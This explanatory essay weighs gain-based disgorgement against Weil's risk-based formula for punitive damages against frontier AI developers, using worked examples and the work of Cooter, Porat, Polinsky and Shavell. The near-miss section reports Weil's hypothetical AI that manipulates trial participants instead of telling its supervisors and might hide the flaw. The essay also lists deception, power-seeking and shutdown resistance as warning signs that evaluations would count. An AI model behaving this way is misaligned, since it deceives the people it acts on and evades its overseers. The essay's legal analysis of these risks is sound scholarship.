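# Gain-based disgorgement as a basis for punitive damages against AI developers

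## Punitive damages, disgorgement and uncollectable AI harm

Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond what a victim lost, to punish a wrongdoer or deter others. One way to set the amount is gain-based disgorgement, in which the defendant hands over whatever it made or saved through the wrong. An AI developer that cuts safety testing short to release a model sooner seems like a natural target for such an award, because the developer can at least roughly estimate what the skipped testing would have cost, while experts disagree enormously about how much harm it would have prevented.

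In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, proposed basing punitive damages on the catastrophe a developer risked rather than on the developer's gain. Nobody seems to have worked out the gain-based alternative in any detail for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Its theory comes from general scholarship on torts and restitution, so applying it to AI developers means extrapolating.

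### Three sums in one accident

Suppose a factory runs a steam boiler without a safety valve, which would have cost $100,000 to buy and maintain. A joint gives way, and the steam ruins $20,000 of a neighbour's stock. Engineers later inspect the boiler and conclude that leaving out the valve had also created a one-in-a-hundred chance of an explosion, which did not happen but would have done $50 million of damage to the street.

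This invented example involves three sums that are easy to confuse. The neighbour lost $20,000, the factory saved $100,000, and the expected harm from the explosion, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its one-in-a-hundred probability, was $500,000.

The neighbour would sue in tort, the branch of law that covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual loss, here $20,000. After paying them, the factory would still be $80,000 better off than a competitor that bought the valve. Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up what it gained, whatever the victim lost. A court that used it to set punitive damages would add at least $80,000, so that the factory paid at least what it had saved. *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages* (Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, 2018) gives the same calculation for a wrongdoer who gains $500 by causing a $100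 loss, with $100 in compensation and a punitive award of at least $400. A harm-based award, sized by the harm the conduct caused or was expected to cause, would start from the $500,000 instead.

American courts have allowed punitive damages since at least 1784, when one awarded them to a poisoning victim, but they remain rare. As Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko describe the law, claimants originally had to show malice, and some states now accept recklessness or even gross negligence. Many states also require stronger proof than in an ordinary civil case, and most cap the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a punitive award is more likely to satisfy due process if it stays within a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages. Nine times $20,000 is $180,000, which is more than enough to take the factory's remaining $80,000 but far too little to charge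 it for a $500,000 risk. The Court allowed for higher multiples where a particularly egregious act causes little economic loss, and the neighbour's lawyer would certainly argue that this was such a case.

### Negligence and strict liability

The neighbour must first establish that the factory is liable. In a negligence claim, he must prove breach, a failure to take the care the law requires. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) gives the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts class these activities as abnormally dangerous, so whoever does them must compensate anyone the rubble or the tiger injures, whatever precautions they took.

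Courts also ask narrow questions in negligence cases. Weil points out that if a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road. In an AI case, a claimant can therefore complain of a skipped test but has little chance of arguing successfully that the developer should not have trained or released the model. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil's summary of his law review article, states that under current law, not building the system does not count as a reasonable precaution.

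Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". If it is, developers could also face product liability, some of it strict. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier systems as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan disagrees on grounds of doctrine and policy. The abnormally dangerous category is for uncommon activities, and dangerous AI capabilities will probably not stay uncommon for long. Developers also capture only part of their models' public benefit, so making them pay for every harm, even when they were careful, could keep useful systems off the market. He would rather keep negligence and let a jury infer breach when a model misbehaves badly enough.

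A gain-based award fits negligence more easily than strict liability. This is an inference from how the two rules work, and neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan makes it. To prove breach, the claimant usually has to name the precaution the developer left out, and the gain is how much better off the developer is for omitting it. Under strict liability nobody has to name a precaution, so the court may have no omission from which to calculate a gain.

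The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in 2025 at the age of sixteen, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan reports that their complaint alleges the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. If a court accepted this allegation, the omitted precaution would be the missing months of testing, and the gain would be the value of the earlier launch, which might be much more than the testers' salaries. Ramakrishnan also thinks that a developer might well owe punitive damages if it released a model knowing there was a highly significant risk of such behaviour by the model, so proving recklessness may not take much more than proving breach.

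### Harm that no court can collect

Compensatory damages already deter to some extent, because a firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid it. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko explain that they deter perfectly only if wrongdoers are always held liable for the harm they wrongfully cause and the damages match the social cost. Neither condition holds for the worst AI outcomes.

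Weil calls uncollectable harms "practically non-compensable". In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he includes human extinction, after which nobody is left to sue, and disasters that stop the courts from functioning. He also includes events that leave society functioning but the defendant insolvent. For example, if an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and the victims' families would recover only a fraction of it.

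Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay what it owes judgment-proof, and this affects its incentives long before any accident. Suppose the factory's assets and insurance total $6 million. The explosion would do $50 million of damage, but the owner can lose only $6 million, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of it costs him an expected $60,000. Even if the $20,000 steam leak were also certain to happen, he would expect to pay $80,000 without the valve, which is less than the $100,000 the valve costs. An owner who considers only his own costs would therefore leave it out, and the neighbours would face $520,000 of expected harm. He would make the same choice if the explosion threatened $5 billion of damage, because he could still lose only $6 million.

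AI developers are far richer than a factory, but the harms in question are larger still. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) compares them with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He doubts that any single AI firm could cover a catastrophe on that scale, and proposes that the other frontier firms pay whatever the responsible one cannot. This would make more money available for compensation, but it would not help where there are no courts or no claimants.

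Insurance does not close the gap either. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, policies top out at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would pay for about a thousand deaths at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. Developers may struggle to get even ordinary cover. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as its potential litigation might require, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves.

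How much this problem matters depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophes are. Weil holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in these uncollectable scenarios. Someone who thinks their probability is near zero will find ordinary damages adequate, or at least no worse for AI than for other industries. But the probability does not have to be high for the problem to matter. In the AXRP interview, Weil gives the example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and an even chance of making $100 billion, which would be a good bet for the company despite being terrible for everyone else.

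### Near misses

If nobody can collect after the catastrophe, the law has to impose damages for the risk earlier, and a court can only do that when somebody brings it a case. That case can come from a near miss, an incident that causes little or no loss but shows that a much larger loss was possible, such as the factory's steam leak. For AI, Weil imagines a system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, and instead of telling its human supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part. Some fall badly ill and sue. Ordinary damages can cover their injuries. But neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and Weil worries that a more capable system with the same flaw might have hidden it until it could do something much worse.

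In such a case, Weil would add punitive damages to reflect the expected uncollectable harm, which is the added probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its size. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people counts as a hundred expected deaths. His formula would spread this charge over the smaller lawsuits that do reach court, but existing law would mostly not let a court apply it. He writes in his article's summary that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised, and that the malice or recklessness requirement would exclude many AI cases. He therefore expects more from legislatures than from judges.

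The approach also needs enough near misses. Weil reckons that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near misses for every uncollectable catastrophe, but only up to ten times that sum if there are ten. With his $10 billion figure for insurance, the ceilings are $10 trillion, which is below Friedman's estimate for the pandemic, and $100 billion, which is below the damage from Katrina.

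Gain-based awards also depend on near misses, because without an incident there is usually no lawsuit and so no award. Some dangerous conduct will cause a catastrophe without causing a near miss first.

### Two kinds of deterrence

Harm-based and gain-based awards have different aims. Harm-based awards aim for optimal deterrence, which makes actors pay the social cost of their conduct and so discourages only conduct whose cost exceeds its benefit. In an example from Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, a wrongdoer causes a $100 loss and has a one-in-four chance of being held liable for it. Total damages of $400 make him expect to pay $100, and he remains free to go ahead if the conduct is worth more than that to him. Weil likewise wants developers to weigh the risk of catastrophe as if it were their own loss, and then decide whether to proceed.

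Complete deterrence makes the prohibited conduct never worth doing. Disgorgement can achieve this because a wrongdoer who always has to give up the gain has no reason to commit the wrong. Economists mostly reserve complete deterrence for conduct with no redeeming value, such as punching somebody out of spite. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko add conduct that has bad effects beyond those tort law addresses, even where the wrongdoer gains more than the victim loses. Cutting safety work at an AI developer could fit that description, because tort law does not address uncollectable harm. One objection is that a developer should be free to skip safety work that is not worth its cost. This objection loses much of its force if courts find breach only where skipping the work was unreasonable, but not all of it, because courts make mistakes and a developer that fears them may run useless tests.

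Whether a gain-based award is worth having against an AI developer then depends on two questions. The first is whether measuring by gain avoids the need to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Weil concedes that the variables in his own formula are difficult to estimate, and opinions vary widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event, while one in ten said 25 percent or more. Such a probability is much harder to prove than the price of a valve.

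Disgorgement is the easier measure, but it can deter less. Suppose the factory's owner thinks there is only a one in four chance that he will ever have to pay. If the total bill would be $100,000, the whole of his saving, his expected cost is $25,000, and he leaves out the valve. If the bill would be $520,000, for the leak and the risked explosion together, his expected cost is $130,000, and he buys the valve. The court could correct the smaller award by multiplying it by four, but only if it knew that the chance was one in four.

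## What a harm-based punitive award has to estimate

The best-known economic argument for punitive damages rests on an old idea, that an award should be increased to make up for the wrongdoer's chance of not having to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award is then the harm divided by the probability of paying, which makes the wrongdoer's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. If that probability is one in four, the total award is four times the harm.

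Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, considers a firm with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could alter its plant so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage, which reduces the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000. The alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. But if the firm expects to pay for only one leak in four, the alteration saves it just $2,500 in expected damages. Quadrupling the damages brings the saving back to $10,000.

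Craswell notes that the relevant probability is the one the firm believes. He also shows that the multiplier has to vary from case to case, because egregious offenders are usually more likely to be caught than marginal ones. Few legal systems attempt to vary it this way. American antitrust law, for instance, triples damages in every case.

### Weil's formula

A multiplier cannot deal with uncollectable harm, because the chance of collecting is zero or close to it, which is why Weil spreads the charge over smaller injuries. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he gives this formula for the punitive damages that one claimant receives:

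S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected uncollectable harm from the developer's conduct. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the conduct, so CP/CT is the claimant's share. The last fraction adjusts that share according to how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP, the elasticity, measures how much precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

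In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives a numerical example of his clinical-trial case. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury concludes that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N is $2 billion. Because the participants all have the same kind of injury, the elasticities cancel, and each receives $20 million in punitive damages. That is 200 times the compensatory damages, far above the single-digit multiple that the Supreme Court prefers.

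In his post on the formula, Weil supposes instead that the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The developer should then pay a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread over the related injury cases. He gives no figure for that value. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, or $800 million for each participant. This leaves out everyone who would have been born later, yet is already eight times what Weil believes insurers would cover.

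The formula turns into a version of Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier if only one incident is possible. Let q be the probability that the incident happens and the developer pays for it, and let C be the victim's loss. The expected compensable harm CT is q × C, the victim's damages CP are C, and with only one kind of injury EP equals EA. So:

S = N × C/(q × C) = N/q

The developer pays N/q with probability q, so its expected payment is N. In the factory example, if the whole explosion counts as uncollectable, N is $500,000 and q is one in four, so the neighbour would receive $2 million on top of his $20,000.

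This works only if CT is the harm that the developer could have expected beforehand. Weil defines it that way, but he then says that estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, and his $20 million figure also uses the harm already done. If the trial was bound to go wrong, the two readings give the same award. But if it had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, a developer facing an award based on the harm done would have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To cover the difference, the total award would have to be $20 billion, and the jury would have to estimate q as well as N. The same shortfall arises when victims never sue, because the developer pays nothing for their share. Weil told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability of at least one near miss before any catastrophe. Where that holds and the victims sue,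 the gap between the two readings is small.

The elasticities concentrate punitive damages on the right injuries. Suppose the trial system was expected to do $10 million of harm by deceiving participants and another $10 million by mixing up units in their doses. Better checks on units would do little to stop an AI system from lying, so dosing errors might have an elasticity of 0.1 and deception an elasticity of 1. With N at $2 billion, a participant with a $100,000 injury would receive about $18 million in punitive damages if deception caused it and about $1.8 million if a dosing error did. Total expected punitive damages would still be $2 billion.

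This arrangement also affects which precautions save the developer money. Halving the expected injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk doubles each remaining victim's share, so the expected punitive bill stays the same. Reducing N can lower the bill even if the number of injuries does not change. But a developer that prevents every compensable injury without reducing the catastrophic risk pays no punitive damages, because nobody sues. Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate the warning signs in this way, and says the formula should therefore put heavy weight on elasticity. That helps only if some cases still reach court.

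### What the jury would have to know

Juries routinely estimate compensatory damages, so CP is not difficult to estimate. Weil thinks CT can be estimated too, because the developer will presumably withdraw a system once it has shown a dangerous flaw.

He suggests estimating N with model evaluations, which test what a system can do and tends to do. Evaluators would list possible routes to a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would take it. The total expected harm from these routes would be a lower bound, since there may be others that nobody tested. He would also count more general warning signs, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down.

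Two honest experts could reach very different estimates. One might see a 10 percent chance that the trial system could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 2 percent chance that it would do so if it could, which gives Weil's N of $2 billion. If the other puts the first probability at 1 percent and agrees on the rest, N is $200 million and each participant's punitive damages fall from $20 million to $2 million. The jury would have no record of past catastrophes to check either estimate against.

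Weil defines N as the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, with the information the developer had or should have had. Evaluators may use the incident to decide which routes to study, but they may not raise their probabilities because it happened. He points out that an incident suggests the system was misaligned but also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the company will probably recall it. He accepts that there may be no single correct value and would let the jury choose from the range of reasonable estimates after hearing the experts.

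This is in some tension with his argument that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. In the AXRP interview he partly resolves the tension by saying that how a system failed can reveal what the developer should have known at the time. That still helps the jury, but less than being able to use everything learned since.

The elasticities may be even harder to estimate. The jury would have to determine which precautions the developer would have taken against this injury, and how much those precautions would have reduced the risk of something that never happened. Weil's post sets out a procedure for estimating N but not the elasticities, and he invites AI safety researchers to work on the problem.

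### Whether rough estimates are good enough

Weil's main defence is that individual awards do not have to be accurate, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. He told AXRP that very noisy verdicts would do as long as they track the risk and juries are not systematically biased. If half of juries awarded $10 million and half $30 million, a developer would expect to pay the same as if they all awarded $20 million.

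The argument holds only if the developer can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the right total is $2 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is right, but a developer that can pay only $2 billion expects to pay $1.1 billion, so the noise removes almost half of the deterrent.

There is also some evidence that juries' errors are not purely random. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. The participants largely agreed about how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. Weil's formula can tolerate random errors because they average out. The more serious problem is that the size of the defendant firm had a pronounced effect on the awards. Firm size plays no part in his formula,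 and the error it introduces does not average out. These were ordinary injury cases in which nobody had to estimate a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how a jury would handle N.

How accurate the award has to be also depends on the liability rule. Craswell points out that if courts applied a standard of care without error, any defendant could avoid paying by meeting it. Any penalty large enough to make meeting the standard worthwhile would then be sufficient, and a much larger one would do no harm. Under strict liability, or where courts make mistakes, even a careful defendant expects to pay something, so every increase in the penalty affects its behavior. Under the strict liability that Weil wants, consistently overestimating N would discourage useful systems, and underestimating it would let some dangerous ones through. In a negligence case over skipped testing, the estimate of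 N could be far off and the award could still be large enough to make testing worthwhile.

Weil also replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it. A regulator needs one to decide how strict to be, and has to make it earlier than a court would, with less information. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it is less clear that it answers people who would base damages on the developer's gain, because that calculation starts from what the developer saved.

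Another option is to keep a harm-based award but give the jury less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson proposed punitive damages that rise by a fixed formula with the number of items an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, that it weights every item equally, and that many of the items are not yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a formula with inputs a jury could easily estimate, and says a legislature could enact one, but he does not think anyone can produce one yet.

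### Trout's objections and his alternative

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the awards Weil proposes, which Weil admits are unprecedented, might violate due process. Injuries correlated with a catastrophe might also be difficult to find, a risk Weil admits as well. Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and highly variable, and to leave out much of the available information.

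His last objection is that the awards would send developers a very noisy signal. A company might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Weil's defence of rough estimates does not address this problem. Unbiased awards are correct on average, but if the amount in each case depends mostly on which expert the jury believed, the developer may not be able to tell which precautions would reduce it.

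Trout would instead have the government charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee based on the model's risk, and the government would act as insurer of last resort. An agency would estimate how bad the possible disasters were, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so he suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

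This scheme has an advantage over punitive damages because it does not need a near miss. But like Weil's formula, it needs a probability of catastrophe. Surveyed experts would estimate that probability before training, whereas Weil would have a jury estimate it after an accident. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

Weil told AXRP that a tax suits carbon emissions better than AI, because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trout makes a similar criticism of American nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own scheme could have the same problem, because his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the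 survey also distinguished careful developers from careless ones, the fee would mainly reward building smaller models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise warns that although good government backstops can make companies bear the cost of uninsurable risks, badly designed ones encourage recklessness.

Weil has kept to his proposal. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the outline of his February 2026 talk at Harvard, combines strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Neither the outline, his 2024 post on the formula, nor his 2024 article on AI governance mentions measuring the award by the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell, however, compared gain with harm as a basis for liability in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm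 to the Victim* (1993). In their 1998 article, they mention that punitive damages may also be needed to take away the illicit gains from malicious acts, regardless of the wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability.

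## How taking away the gain deters a developer

A harm-based award puts a price on the conduct, since a company can still do the harm and pay for it, whereas taking away the gain enforces a prohibition. The legal economist Cooter (1999) uses this distinction in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* to work out when courts should punish and how much.

Cooter starts by asking why the law should prohibit anything. Suppose compensation always left victims as happy as if they had never been injured. They would not care whether the injury happened, and the law might as well let the injurer decide. One reply is that markets usually find prices more cheaply than courts do. If people could take Cooter's golf clubs and compensate him later, a court would have to work out what the clubs were worth to him. Because the law forbids theft, anyone who wants them has to agree on a price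 with him instead.

Cooter is more interested in the reply that money cannot compensate for some losses. A parent may feel that no sum would make up for the death of a child, and then a court has no correct price to set. Cooter thinks liability in such cases should aim to deter people from taking more risk than the community's standards allow.

Hylton (1998), in *Punitive Damages and the Economic Theory of Penalties*, justifies prohibition on different grounds. According to Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, Hylton would have a court compare the costs of the conduct with the gains from it, and apply a gain-based remedy only if the costs are greater. Hylton says that eliminating the offender's prospect of gain generally achieves complete deterrence. On this view, it does not matter whether money could compensate for the loss, because society has no reason to let anyone pay to do something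 whose costs exceed its gains.

### Paying to skip safety tests

The following example extends the reasoning in Cooter's article and Huang's account of Hylton to AI, which neither discusses. Suppose a developer skips a set of safety tests on a new model and releases it early, which makes it $100 million better off than if it had run them. The omission adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected uncollectable harm is $1 billion. It also creates a 10 percent chance of a smaller incident for which the developer has to pay $50 million in compensation. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a court would find the omission a breach.

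Cooter's argument for a prohibition seems to apply even more strongly here than to the parent. No sum could compensate for human extinction. Money could in theory compensate for $10 trillion of damage to buildings and businesses, but the developer would never pay the full amount.

Hylton's test leads to the same conclusion. The tests would have cost the developer $100 million and prevented about $1 billion of expected harm, so skipping them was a net loss for society.

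The argument for making a developer pay for the harm it causes, rather than give up its gain, is that a court may misjudge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose tests would cost the developer $2 billion and prevent about $1 billion in expected harm. If the developer expected to pay for the harm, it would skip the tests, and society would be about $1 billion better off. If it expected to lose whatever it saved, it would run them anyway. In principle, a negligence claim would fail here because a court that compared the two figures would find no breach. But the developer probably knows more about its tests than the judge does, and damages based on harm would let it use that knowledge.

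Supporters of a price could add Ramakrishnan's worry that heavy liability may keep useful systems off the market. *Drivers, Doctors, and Liability Externalities* argues more generally that a doctor who negligently breaks a patient's leg should pay less than a driver who breaks a pedestrian's, because doctors create benefits beyond their fees, whereas even careful drivers impose risks that nobody charges them for. The article proposes disgorgement damages for accidents as one measure courts could use for some activities. If AI developers resemble doctors, this argument favours the smaller, gain-based award. But they also resemble drivers, since a careful developer may still create some risk of a catastrophe and pay nothing for it.

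Which resemblance matters more depends on how large one thinks the remaining risk is. The case for the prohibition is stronger when a developer clearly should have run a test, because the court has already decided that the test was worth its cost. Cooter's version also needs a community standard for how careful people should be. He says Californian drivers apparently have one about children's seat belts. AI developers have far fewer settled standards, and where there are none, the court has to weigh the cost of the test against the risk.

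### The break-even point

Disgorgement that removes exactly the gain only returns the wrongdoer to the financial position it would have been in without the wrong. Cooter calls this perfect disgorgement and defines it as the sum that leaves the injurer indifferent between causing the injury and paying, and not causing it. If the developer gained $100 million by skipping the tests and were certain to pay $100 million, it would have no financial reason either to skip them or to run them. Yet Huang notes that judges have called disgorgement "strong medicine", and that lawyers often reserve it for cases where ordinary damages are too weak.

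Huang measures a developer's gain against its best lawful alternative. If a developer skipped tests and released a model early, the alternative was to run the tests and release the model later. Its gain is therefore the value of the earlier release plus the money it saved on testing, and does not include its other profits from the model. A court that took all the profits would go beyond disgorgement.

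Something besides losing the gain has to persuade the developer not to go ahead. Huang mentions the cost of the lawsuit, damage to the defendant's reputation and lost opportunities. These may matter a good deal to an AI developer that depends on the trust of large customers, but they are hard to predict, and other factors weaken deterrence. For example, a developer that receives its gain this year and pays in five years comes out ahead unless the award includes interest.

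The simplest way to deter a developer by taking away the gain is to set the award slightly above it. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, imagine a doctor who omits a test costing 20 that would have prevented side effects costing the patient 100. Liability of slightly more than 20 is enough to make her run the test, far less than the 100 she would pay in compensation.

Polinsky and Shavell generally prefer damages based on harm, partly because courts may underestimate the gain. But they accept that in negligence cases it might be better to charge the gain plus a margin large enough to cover most such errors, because collecting damages is expensive. They cite a 1987 estimate that tort cases other than car accidents cost nearly a dollar in legal fees and related expenses for every dollar the defendant pays. If a smaller award deters just as well, the parties have less reason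 to spend money on litigation.

Huang also uses the break-even point to argue that courts could sometimes substitute disgorgement for harm-based damages without changing what defendants decide to do.

### When the developer may never have to pay

Taking away the gain can fail to deter a wrongdoer who is not certain to have to pay. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an act that brings a gain of $100 and has a 50 percent chance of causing a $500 harm. The expected harm is $250, which is more than the gain. But a wrongdoer who has to give up the $100 only when the harm happens expects to pay $50, so he still comes out $50 ahead on average. If the damages were $500 instead, he would expect to pay $250 and would not act.

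A developer that skips its tests saves money whether or not anything goes wrong. If nothing does, it keeps everything it saved, so the damages in cases where something does go wrong have to make up for the savings it keeps in the others. Compensatory damages do not need this adjustment, because they are measured by the loss, and there is no loss in the cases where the developer owes nothing.

Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, propose dividing the gain by the probability of liability. If B is the gain and q is the probability that the omission leads to an incident for which the developer pays, a total award of L makes it expect to pay q × L. Setting that equal to the gain gives:

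L = B/q

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a wrongdoer gains $100 and has a one-half chance of being held liable, so damages are $200. He expects to pay $100, exactly what he gained, and slightly higher damages deter him. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Disgorgement for Accidents*, describe the result as the minimum liability needed to give injurers efficient incentives to take care. They acknowledge that it departs from current law, which they say usually sets damages equal to the victim's loss for accidents and the injurer's gain for intentional wrongs.

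Cooter had already used almost the same formula for losses that money cannot compensate. Suppose community standards require a person to spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000. If he skips it and the child dies, Cooter would set the damages at $100 divided by 0.0001, which is $1 million. A company facing those damages would spend up to $100 to reduce its chance of paying them by one in 10,000, so it would take the precaution.

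Cooter calls this the risk-equivalent method because it equates money with a risk rather than with a life. The jury decides how careful the defendant should have been, not what the child's life was worth. Cooter thinks juries judge care more reliably than they set damages. Kahneman and colleagues' finding that people agreed about outrageous conduct but not about dollar amounts lends some support to this view.

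Basing damages on the developer's gain would be very attractive in an AI case because the court would not have to value the lost lives, whose value might run to quadrillions of dollars. But the method does not work if it is applied directly to the catastrophe. In the running example, dividing the $100 million gain by the one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe gives $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. The award has to be imposed for a smaller incident, so the formula uses the 10 percent chance that the developer will pay for one.

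Cooter also uses a slightly different probability, the reduction in the chance of an accident, whereas Cooter and Porat use the chance of liability, which is smaller if some victims never sue or cannot prove their case. If only half the deaths in Cooter's example led to a successful claim, the damages would have to be $2 million.

### Two reasons to increase an award

Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, which Cooter calls the rule of the reciprocal, corrects only for the chance that wrongdoers escape liability. In Cooter's example, an injurer causes $10,000 of harm, has an even chance of paying for it, and could comply with the law for $6,000. Doubling the damages to $20,000 makes him comply.

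The gain-based total in that example is $6,000 divided by a half, or $12,000. It deters him as surely as $20,000 does, though with no margin. This agrees with Cooter's general view that courts should usually impose the smallest punishment that deters.

Cooter would not apply the reciprocal rule to the *Exxon Valdez*, the oil tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Everybody was sure to hear about the spill, so the company could not have expected to escape liability. This is right for harm-based damages, but a court making a gain-based award would still have to divide the gain from the voyage by the probability of a spill, because most badly supervised voyages do not end in one and a shipping company saves money on all of them. Likewise, even if every AI incident came to light and every victim sued, a court would have to allow for the many times that a developer could skip its tests without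 an incident.

### Different ways to calculate the same award

Cooter and Porat describe three forms of their award that have the same effect on incentives but require different information. Their 2014 paper calls this result an equivalence theorem and concludes that a court can use whichever form fits the information it has. Huang, citing their work among others, describes two ways of accounting for the times a risk did no harm.

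The court can count everything the defendant saved through its conduct, including the times when nothing went wrong. Suppose a company leaves the $100,000 safety valve out of the boilers at 20 factories and has to pay for accidents at four of them. It saved $2 million, so the court could charge it $500,000 for each accident, including compensation. The court needs reliable records of where the company left the valve out, what it saved and how many accidents it will have to pay for, but nobody has to estimate a probability in advance.

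Alternatively, the court can multiply the gain from the single omission. If the company had a one-in-five chance of paying for each missing valve, the court multiplies $100,000 by five and again gets $500,000. This method suits a defendant that committed the wrong only once, but someone has to estimate the probability of paying.

Frontier developers would usually be in that position. They release major models a few times a year at most, each model differs from the last, and the omitted tests may differ too. Adding up the savings from the whole course of conduct might work for a routine check that a company skips on hundreds of small product updates. For tests omitted from a single major release, the court would have one omission and one gain to consider, and would have to estimate q.

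A court could also overcharge a developer by forgetting that one omission may lead to several claims. If the developer's model injures 20 people in the same incident, the B/q total covers all of them together. If the court expected the omission to cause two separate incidents, it would have to assign half the gain to each. Huang's first method avoids this error because it starts from the total saved and can take it only once.

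### How much of the award is punitive

The developer pays compensation first, and this already removes some of its gain. The punitive part is whatever is still missing:

punitive damages = B/q − C, or zero if this is negative

The punitive part of a gain-based award is the gain divided by the chance of having to pay, minus compensation, and it is often negative. A doctor who omits a test costing 20 and is certain to pay 100 in compensation loses far more than she saved, so no punitive damages are needed. If she had only a one in four chance of paying, the total needed to deter her would be 80, which is still less than 100. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, which divides the harm by the same chance, would make her pay 400. At a one in ten chance, the gain-based total rises to 200 and the punitive part to 100.

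Most ordinary accidents resemble the doctor's case, which is why Cooter and Porat describe their award as smaller than compensation. A precaution worth taking costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the defendant pays for all that harm, compensation alone makes skipping the precaution unprofitable.

So the punitive part is positive only if compensation leaves the omission profitable, which happens when B is larger than q × C. This can happen because victims collect too rarely, as in Cooter's example of the $10,000 harm, where the punitive part would be $2,000. It can also happen because nobody can collect for most of the harm, as with the explosion that would have bankrupted the factory. If the factory had a one in four chance of paying, the total for its $100,000 saving would be $400,000. Subtracting the neighbour's $20,000 loss leaves $380,000 in punitive damages.

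Cooter would object to calling most of this money "punitive." He distinguishes damages that exceed the victim's loss from damages that exceed the injurer's gain, and says the gain is the correct baseline where the law aims to deter forbidden acts. By that measure, an award of exactly B/q is not punitive. He also says courts cause confusion when they call an award punitive although its purpose is to fill a gap in compensation.

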